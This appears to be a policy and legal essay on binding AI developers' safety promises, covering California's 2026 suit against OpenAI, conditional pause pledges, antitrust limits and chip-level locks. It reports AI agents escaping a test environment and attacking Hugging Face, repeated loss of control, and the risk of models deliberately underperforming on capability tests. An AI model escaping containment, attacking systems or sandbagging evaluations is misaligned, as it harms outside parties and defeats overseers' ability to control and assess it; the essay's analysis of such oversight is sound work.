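On 16 November 2026, Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group in San Francisco Superior Court. The case arose from the July attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents carried out after escaping from a test environment. The state's claims about OpenAI's conduct are so far allegations. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reported at the time of filing that no court had ruled on whether OpenAI broke the law.

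The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* makes two claims, and the one under the Unfair Competition Law relies partly on OpenAI's own words. The state alleges that OpenAI repeatedly assured the public that it monitored its models closely and tested them in secure environments. According to the complaint, the company actually ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped, "failed to comply with its own internal policies", and kept testing when it had evidence that its safeguards could not contain the models.

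Breaking an internal policy is not normally illegal, but the allegation, if true, would help to prove that OpenAI's public assurances were misleading. If OpenAI told people that it tested its models under strict control, but its staff did not meet its own definition of strict control, the state could hold the company to that definition without needing an expert to say what good practice is. OpenAI might answer that its policies left room for judgment, or that a safeguard can fail even if the company described it honestly.

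The second claim is public nuisance, an old doctrine about conduct that harms or endangers a whole community. The state argues that OpenAI's testing put businesses, public institutions and internet users at risk, and that the potential harm outweighs the social value of testing unsafely. Because this claim doesn't depend on any promise, a developer that had published nothing about safety could be liable in the same way if the court accepts the argument.

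Neither claim is for breach of the 2025 memorandum, although the defendants include the Foundation that signed it. The state also did not bring a separate claim under Senate Bill 53. The Unfair Competition Law lets the state seek remedies beyond a civil penalty. According to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from them. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reported that the changes would include monitoring systems and secure testing environments. The state also seeks the return of money gained through unfair competition, and penalties of $2,500 against each defendant for each violation.

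Those penalties could be small or very large, depending on what a court counts as a violation. OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK points out that this is the company's own count of lost control, not of confirmed cyberattacks. If each of 80 incidents counted once against each of the two named defendants, the total would be $400,000. Courts have sometimes counted misleading messages instead. On that basis, a California appeal court in 2022 upheld penalties of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic mesh implants. If a million Californians had each received one misleading assurance from OpenAI, the maximum would be $2.5 billion per defendant.

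OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, told CBS News that the state seemed to be singling out his company for a problem that every leading lab had found (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). He said the company had made an extensive and transparent effort since July to understand and correct its models' misbehaviour. In his statement to the Associated Press, he cited the company's technical and independent reports, stronger safeguards, and a new framework for identifying agents that depart from their instructions. He also said OpenAI would keep working constructively with Bonta's office.

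The first part of this reply is more relevant to the nuisance claim than to the deception claim. If every leading lab has trouble controlling its agents, a judge may be slower to conclude that OpenAI's methods were unreasonable. But the fact that rivals have the same problem doesn't excuse a company that tells customers it has the problem under control, since it could have told those customers about the difficulty instead.

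The two sides also disagree about how open OpenAI has been. The complaint alleges that the company answered the attorney general's subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew of. When Bonta's office served a subpoena in October, Pusateri said that OpenAI looked forward to continuing to work with the office. Legal power to demand documents is clearly better than Apollo's right to request access, but a company with good lawyers can still delay complying with a subpoena.

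Other states have used deception law against OpenAI for different reasons. In June 2026, Florida sued over ChatGPT's effects on users, combining deceptive-practice claims with negligence and product liability, according to Bloomberg Law's *Florida Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns* (2026). By November, at least eight states had sued over harms from the chatbot. Because an AI developer sells nationwide, its statements may have to satisfy many attorneys general, and a settlement with one doesn't release it from the others' claims.

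### Whether liability makes developers promise less

A drawback of all these laws is that a company's lawyers will advise it to promise less if it can be punished for breaking a specific promise but not for failing to make one. An attorney general would have a simple case if a developer broke draft (c), since he could compare two dates. He could do almost nothing with a statement that the developer "takes safety extremely seriously", because courts treat such vague boasts as sales talk that no reasonable person relies on. The laws may also discourage disclosure. Bonta's complaint draws on OpenAI's own incident reports, which Pusateri offered as evidence of good faith.

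Nike said less in public for a short time after the *Kasky* ruling. When it settled the case in 2003, it announced that it would not publish its corporate responsibility report for the previous financial year and would continue to limit its public appearances in California. It later resumed reporting, and in 2005 it published a list of its suppliers' factories.

Evidence from American securities law suggests the same thing. In 1995 Congress gave companies more protection from lawsuits over forecasts that turned out wrong. Marilyn Johnson, Ron Kasznik and Karen Nelson studied technology and pharmaceutical companies before and after the change, and found in 2001 that more of them issued forecasts afterward, and issued them more often. If the reduced liability caused this increase, greater liability could plausibly discourage companies from making statements about the future. But an earnings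 forecast can fail through bad luck, whereas a developer largely controls whether it keeps the sample pledge.

The record for AI is short and ambiguous. In December 2025, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet its duties under Senate Bill 53 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. A company with two documents can put what it is sure of achieving in the legally enforceable one and its more ambitious plans in the other. Two months after publishing the framework, Anthropic dropped the voluntary policy's promise to pause. It cited competition, not legal risk, and the statute probably didn't apply to that policy, so the timing is weak evidence that liability played a part.

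Losing some promises may also do little harm. A developer that would delete the sample pledge as soon as a court could enforce it was probably not going to keep it in June. Regulators and customers can learn from the deletion what they would otherwise have learned too late. And a developer that does intend to keep its word can gain from liability, as Schelling's buyer gained from his bet, because people have more reason to believe a promise when breaking it would cost the developer money.

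Losing candid information about incidents and failed tests would be worse, because outsiders cannot get it any other way. The good-faith exception in Senate Bill 53 helps prevent this, because a company that makes an honest and reasonable mistake about its own compliance has not broken the rule on false statements. Lawmakers could also reduce penalties for breaches that developers promptly report themselves, and set some minimum safeguards in law so that developers could not lower their obligations by saying less.

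## Promises conditional on rivals, and technical locks

A legal minimum also binds a developer's rivals, so the developer has less reason to fear that they will overtake it if it complies. Where the law sets no minimum, a developer can make its promise depend on what its rivals do. For example, it might promise to pause if the other leading developers pause and a verifier confirms that they have.

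This conditional pledge is less demanding than the sample pledge, which would require the developer to wait in June even if a rival launched. It is more demanding than a promise the developer can withdraw whenever it likes, such as draft (a). The developer doesn't control whether its rivals pause, just as the seller of the car doesn't control the rain. Once they have paused and the verifier has confirmed it, the developer must pause too, even if it no longer wants to.

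When a promise depends on what rivals do, someone other than the developer has to decide whether the condition has been met. OpenAI's clause on rivals that release high-risk systems leaves that decision to OpenAI, so the company keeps some of the freedom that a right to withdraw would give it.

### A game with two developers

Suppose developers A and B are equally advanced, and each can either pause or race. The payoffs below are invented and combine profit with safety.

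| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 3 each | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| **A races** | A gets 4, B gets 0 | 1 each |

Without an agreement, A does better by racing whatever B does. If B pauses, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by pausing. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by pausing. The same is true of B, so both race and get 1 each, although each would get 3 if both paused. If A promises unconditionally to pause, B can race and get 4 while A gets 0.

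Now suppose each can sign a pledge to pause that takes effect only if the other signs too. If B signs, A gets 3 by signing and 1 by refusing, since B's pledge would then not take effect and both would race. If B refuses, both race and A gets 1 whether or not it signs. Signing therefore never leaves A worse off than refusing, and it leaves A better off if B signs.

This result depends on A making its promise conditional on B's signature rather than on B's pause. If A had promised to match any pause, and B had already bound itself to pause whatever A did, A would have to pause and get 3 when it could have raced and got 4.

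Signing is safe only if the other side then keeps its word. Suppose A signs and secretly keeps training. Let *d* be the chance that B detects this in time to race too. A gets 4 if it escapes detection and 1 if it doesn't, so breaking the pledge pays when

4(1 − *d*) + *d* > 3.

The left side simplifies to 4 − 3*d*, so a developer gains from a secret breach whenever *d* is below one third. To deter a breach, the verifier must have at least a one-in-three chance of catching it.

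The verifier needs a higher chance of catching A if detection is slow. If B finds out only halfway through the planned pause, A has raced alone for half the time and against B for the other half, which is worth 2.5 to A on average, and the required chance rises to two in three. A penalty lowers the required chance. If A would also forfeit a stake worth 2, and B would find out at once, one in five would be enough.

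The model also leaves out false alarms by the verifier. If the verifier wrongly reports a breach 20 per cent of the time and the pause then collapses, A's payoff from keeping the pledge falls to 2.6. The verifier would then need about a 47 per cent chance of catching a real breach to make keeping the pledge worthwhile for A.

Adding more developers raises the problem of how many must sign. If the pledge needs all five leading companies, any one of them can block it, but if four are enough, each may hope to be the one that stays out and races while the others pause. The companies may also be in unequal positions. A leader that expects to win an open race might value racing at 3.5 and refuse a pause worth 3, while a company far behind might sign mainly to catch up.

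*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) uses a simple model of this kind to estimate when states would keep an agreement on AI. It estimates that the agreement would be stable if breaking it gave a state no more than a 75 per cent chance of winning the race, uncoordinated development carried at least a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe, and winning was worth less than about 1.5 times as much as the existing balance of power. By a rough calculation that treats losing as worth nothing, a state at all three limits could expect to get 0.9 × 0.75 × 1.5, or about 1.01, times as much by leaving as by staying, so it would have almost no reason to leave. Nobody knows whether real governments or companies meet these conditions.

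### Getting everyone to sign

Signing neither helps nor hurts a developer that expects its rival to refuse, so two suspicious developers could both leave the pledge unsigned.

Economists have studied the same difficulty in paying for public goods, such as a bridge that everyone can use. Under an assurance contract, people pledge money towards the bridge but pay only if the pledges cover its cost. Mark Bagnoli and Barton Lipman showed in 1989 that, setting aside outcomes that depend on implausible behaviour, such refundable pledges can get a worthwhile project built when contributors know how much each of them values it. In 1998 Alexander Tabarrok proposed a stronger version, the dominant assurance contract. If too few people pledge, the organiser pays a bonus to those who did, so pledging is better than refusing even for someone who expects the project to fail.

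In the two-developer game, a foundation could promise to pay 0.1 to any developer that signed when its rival did not. A developer that signed would then get 1.1 if its rival refused and 3 if its rival signed, while a developer that refused would get 1 either way. Both developers should therefore sign, and the foundation should never have to pay. It would still need enough money to make the offer credible, which could be a lot for companies of this size.

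An assurance contract helps developers start a pause, but sustaining it requires verification and penalties, because they have to keep it up every day while the temptation to cheat remains. A bridge, by contrast, stays built once people have paid for it.

The Anh Han, Tom Lenaerts, Francisco Santos and Luís Moniz Pereira modelled such penalties in *Voluntary Safety Commitments Provide an Escape from Over-Regulation in AI Development* (2022). In their model, pairs of developers race for a prize over many rounds. Working safely costs more and takes longer, but working unsafely risks an accident that wipes out the developer's gains. Over time, developers tend to copy strategies that have earned more.

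In the model, developers' behavior depends on the risk of an accident. When the risk is high, they learn to work safely without any rules. When it is low, they cut corners, and society is better off because innovation is faster. In between, unsafe work spreads even though society would be better off without it. Punishing everyone who takes risks helps in the middle range but also slows useful work when the risk is low. The model then adds a voluntary agreement to work safely, with sanctions only for developers who join and then break it. This produces safe work in the middle range and leaves developers free to move fast when the risk is low, whether their peers or an institution impose the sanctions.

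That is encouraging for conditional pledges, but the accident in this model hurts only the developer that caused it. The disasters that worry AI developers would also hurt careful companies and people outside the race. A developer might refuse to sign because the danger to itself is low, even though the danger to everyone is high. The model also assumes that someone can detect and punish a broken pledge.

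### What developers have offered each other

OpenAI's 2018 Charter contains an early conditional promise. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) quotes OpenAI's commitment to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does. The rival doesn't have to do anything in return, but OpenAI can decide that no rival is sufficiently aligned with its values.

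In June 2026, Anthropic came closer to the pledge in the game. Its research institute wrote in an essay that "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause", provided that Anthropic's leading rivals verifiably did the same. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) quotes the essay's conditions for a meaningful pause. Several well-resourced labs in several countries would have to stop under the same conditions and check that the others had stopped, and the agreement would have to specify what starts the pause, what ends it and who decides. The essay did not set those terms. "We expect that we would" is also a prediction, so in contract law the statement is closer to draft (a) than to a promise.

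In his essay of 12 September, Amodei proposed embedded evaluators and, as a second step, that democratic governments and industry govern the pace of AI together. He asked for an antitrust waiver so that competing labs could discuss joint limits, and Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed variations on his proposal within hours, according to Miller (2026), in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*. Two days later, Altman said that OpenAI did not intend to wait for an exemption or legislation. Stan (2026) reported in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed the next day that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

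None of these endorsements specified when a company would have to slow down or by how much, so they were not an exchange of conditional pledges. By early December, the companies had announced no joint limit on pace. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), which reprints an Axios article, reported no new laws and no real enforcement eleven weeks after Amodei's essay. On 30 November, Altman and Brockman made another non-binding proposal for an agreement, with shared limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence and a requirement that labs prove their safeguards before crossing each threshold.

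The White House Accord has produced firmer dates, though they cover oversight rather than the pace of development. On 3 December its signatories agreed to set up an internal team and hire an external auditor by the end of the month, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Such auditors could later help verify a pause if the companies ever agreed to one.

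Anthropic's position has also become less clear. In his November essay, Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. That objection doesn't apply to a pause that includes those states. Mowshowitz therefore wanted Amodei to say whether he would support a pause if and only if every relevant party joined, a question from the writer Scott Alexander. A conditional pledge is of little use to rivals who can't tell whether the developer making it wants them to accept.

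Anthropic's own waiting period suggests how much the condition matters. Amodei proposed a law requiring developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to help build its successor. In the meantime, Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait on its own, as Parekh's newsletter post *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (2026) reported. The two-developer game predicts a shorter wait when a company cannot count on its rivals to match it, though Anthropic may have had other reasons for starting with one.

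### Whether competitors may agree to pause

When two developers exchange conditional pledges to pause, each becomes a counterparty that could ordinarily enforce the other's promise under contract law. But section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, forbids agreements in restraint of trade, and courts will not order a company to carry out an unlawful agreement. If a joint pause violated the Act, developers could be sued for keeping their promises, and they would have little legal recourse against a rival that broke its promise.

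Courts assess most agreements between competitors under the rule of reason, which weighs their benefits for competition against their harms. They condemn a few kinds without considering any justification, including agreements to fix prices or limit output. Felstead, a fellow at the Center for Law & AI Risk, warns that a joint pause could fall into this group because the companies would be agreeing not to develop or release products.

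The legal risk depends on how the commitment is designed. Felstead examines a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer pauses when its model fails a test for dangerous capabilities. The other developers then learn of the failure and pause work on similar models until someone has dealt with the danger. If each company decides for itself whether to pause, there is no agreement and little legal risk. A formal pact between the companies carries the most risk. Separate contracts with a shared auditor would be easier to defend than a pact, but one company's failed test would still stop another's work. The features that make a pledge credible in the two-developer game, such as a clear commitment, verification and a penalty for defecting, are also the best evidence that the companies made an agreement.

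Even under the rule of reason, a court might refuse to consider safety. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected this as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act, which assumes that competition is good for the public. Felstead thinks judges might be more lenient when an agreement addresses catastrophic risks to people outside the market. A pause limited to models similar to one that has failed a test seems easier to defend on this ground than a general agreement to slow down.

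Four subscribers to AI services have already brought the question to court. In *Buist v. Anthropic*, filed in California on 18 September 2026, they allege that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI agreed to slow the improvement of competing products. The plaintiffs argue that this reduces the value of paid subscriptions, but they do not object to each company slowing down on its own (Huamani 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI*). Stan notes that the complaint relies entirely on public statements and press reports, and describes the deal as "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". The complaint also cites Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were taking a legal risk.

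The plaintiffs can draw on *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), in which the Supreme Court held that competitors can form an unlawful conspiracy by accepting an invitation to join a common plan. But *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) requires a complaint to include facts that plausibly suggest an agreement, not just similar behaviour. Public support for the vague idea of pacing looks like weak evidence of an agreement, though Lehane's confirmation of private talks makes it somewhat stronger. A signed conditional pledge would establish that there was an agreement. Koenig (2026) reported in *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit* that in late October the parties were still arguing over whether SpaceXAI could separate its part of the case and take it to arbitration.

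Government involvement could reduce the antitrust risk, but informal encouragement is not enough. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum* (1940), oil companies that had fixed prices claimed that officials had known and approved, but this did not give them immunity. The White House therefore could not make a joint pause lawful simply by hosting the meeting where companies agreed to it.

Formal guidance from the Justice Department or the Federal Trade Commission would help more. A company can ask the department for a business-review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to challenge a proposed arrangement. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* cites a 2014 policy statement in which the two agencies assured companies that they could generally share technical information about cyber threats. That statement is a useful model for sharing dangerous test results, but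 a joint decision on when to release products is much closer to what cartels do. Guidance also leaves state attorneys general and private plaintiffs free to sue, and private plaintiffs who win can recover three times their losses.

Only Congress can create a new antitrust exemption. Federal Trade Commission chairman Andrew Ferguson has said that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning it would protect the leading companies from new competitors. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* makes the same objection to Amodei's plan. The objection is reasonable, because companies allowed to discuss how fast to release models could also use those discussions to protect their profits. A narrow exemption could cover only pauses that an outside tester triggers, and require the companies to publish the terms.

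A law requiring every developer to pause at a specified threshold would largely remove the antitrust problem, because companies that obey the same statute are not conspiring with one another. Developers may also lobby together for such a law, and American courts have generally protected joint lobbying since *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961). In his September essay, quoted in The American Conservative, Amodei considers regulation the most effective way to set the pace because it also covers companies that refuse to cooperate. In the game, a mandatory pause with adequate monitoring gives each developer a payoff of 3 without relying on either to sign. But Congress had passed no such law by December, and critics disagree about what one should require. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that Representative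 Greg Casar wants a permanent ban on AI too powerful for humans to control.

### Locks that the owner cannot open

A technical lock would prevent a developer from breaking its promise, whereas a contract or statute only imposes consequences for breaking it. Petrie and colleagues propose a lock for AI chips called a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. It would enclose a chip in a tamper-proof case with a second processor that checks what goes into and out of the chip. If someone tried to open the case, the device would erase the secret key it uses to sign its reports, and it could also disable the chip permanently.

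An outside authority could set rules for these chips, but Petrie and colleagues also describe a mode in which the owner binds itself. It would work as follows:

1. The owner chooses a rule and a fixed term. For example, its chips will not contribute to any training run above 10^26 operations for the next twelve months.
2. The second processor blocks any operation that would break the rule. The owner cannot cancel the rule before the term ends, even if it changes its mind.
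3. The device sends other parties a signed message proving that the commitment is in force, so they don't have to take the owner's word for it.
4. The owner renews the commitment some time before it expires. If renewal is due two months early and doesn't happen, rivals have two months' warning that the owner may be about to race.

Two developers would each want the other to lock its chips first, since the one that goes first could end up pausing alone. Making one company's lock depend directly on another's is technically difficult. Petrie and colleagues suggest that the parties take turns, each locking a fraction of its chips and waiting for the other to do the same. If they lock a tenth at a time, the company that goes first would have only a tenth of its chips locked if its rival didn't follow. The developers' agreement to take turns could still raise the antitrust problem, because the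 hardware changes only how they enforce it.

The lock also binds particular chips rather than the company, so a developer could lock every chip it owns and then rent others, or have an affiliate train the model. The verifier would need a reliable inventory of the chips available to the company and evidence of how the unlocked ones were being used.

### What a chip can check

Hardware can enforce rules about computation. Each device would attach a signed record of its work to its results, and later devices would add to that record until it showed the computing power used for the whole training run. Similar records could show how much data the developer used. A device could also prevent a model from running except on approved chips with a specified filter switched on.

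A chip cannot verify whether safeguards S are adequate. Petrie and colleagues give the example of a model that searches software for vulnerabilities, where the computation may look the same whether the user plans to repair or exploit them. Devices could run automated tests for level X and block further training if the model scored too high. But a developer might train the model to do badly on those tests, and the problem of preventing this is unsolved.

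Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) emphasise in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that even perfect verification of a technical rule would not show that the rule serves its purpose. A limit on computing power, for example, weakens as methods improve. If a model above level X takes 2 × 10^26 operations to train today, a limit of 10^26 prevents it, but the same limit would allow it if researchers halved the computation needed within a year.

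Draft (c) shows how to combine a lock with human judgment. Petrie and colleagues describe operating licences, digital permissions without which a chip will not perform certain tasks. The developer could keep its model encrypted so that it runs only on locked chips, and set those chips to serve customers only after verifier V has signed a licence. V would still decide whether the safeguards are in place, but the developer could not launch first and pay damages later. A mistaken or dishonest certificate would also open the lock, so V's independence would matter as much as before.

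No developer could use the complete system yet. Petrie and colleagues estimated in April 2025 that strong physical security and sophisticated verification could take several years to develop. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) thought engineers could design and test one version of flexHEG in under two years and fit it to existing chips, but they judged that the great majority of the verification methods they reviewed were not ready. Baker and colleagues found that many of the technologies had not been built or thoroughly tested, and that states could probably get round the chip-based ones until research had progressed substantially.

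These assessments mostly assume that a government is trying to cheat. A company under domestic law has fewer resources for breaking into a sealed device and more employees who might report it, so a weaker lock might be enough. Developers that wanted to verify a pause sooner could use existing methods. Inspectors could visit data centres and count chips, and companies could protect whistleblowers and let a verifier interview staff. Scher and Thiergart argue that such access can often replace the missing technology. It would show rivals whether a developer had stopped, but it could not prevent the developer from starting again.

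### Locking in a mistake

The main danger of a lock is that no one can lift it early, which is also its strength. Suppose a developer locks its chips in March for twelve months, and in June its researchers find that fixing a dangerous flaw in a model requires retraining it with slightly more computation than the rule allows. A board could amend a policy, and a counterparty could waive a contract, but the chips would block the retraining until the following March. An error in the rule's code could do similar harm, or leave a loophole that rivals cannot close during the term.

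The parties could allow the rule to be changed if several of them sign the update. Petrie and colleagues suggest this for agreements between states, partly because a single party able to set rules for the world's AI chips would have great power over the chips' owners. If the agreement is between two companies, V should also have to sign, as with amendments to draft (c). Otherwise A and B could release the locks together whenever both wanted to race.

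A shorter term limits the damage from a mistake without giving anyone a key. With a three-month term, the developer would already have had one chance to correct the rule by June, but its rivals could rely on the pause for only three months at a time. The companies could start with short terms and lengthen them as they gained confidence that the rule worked.
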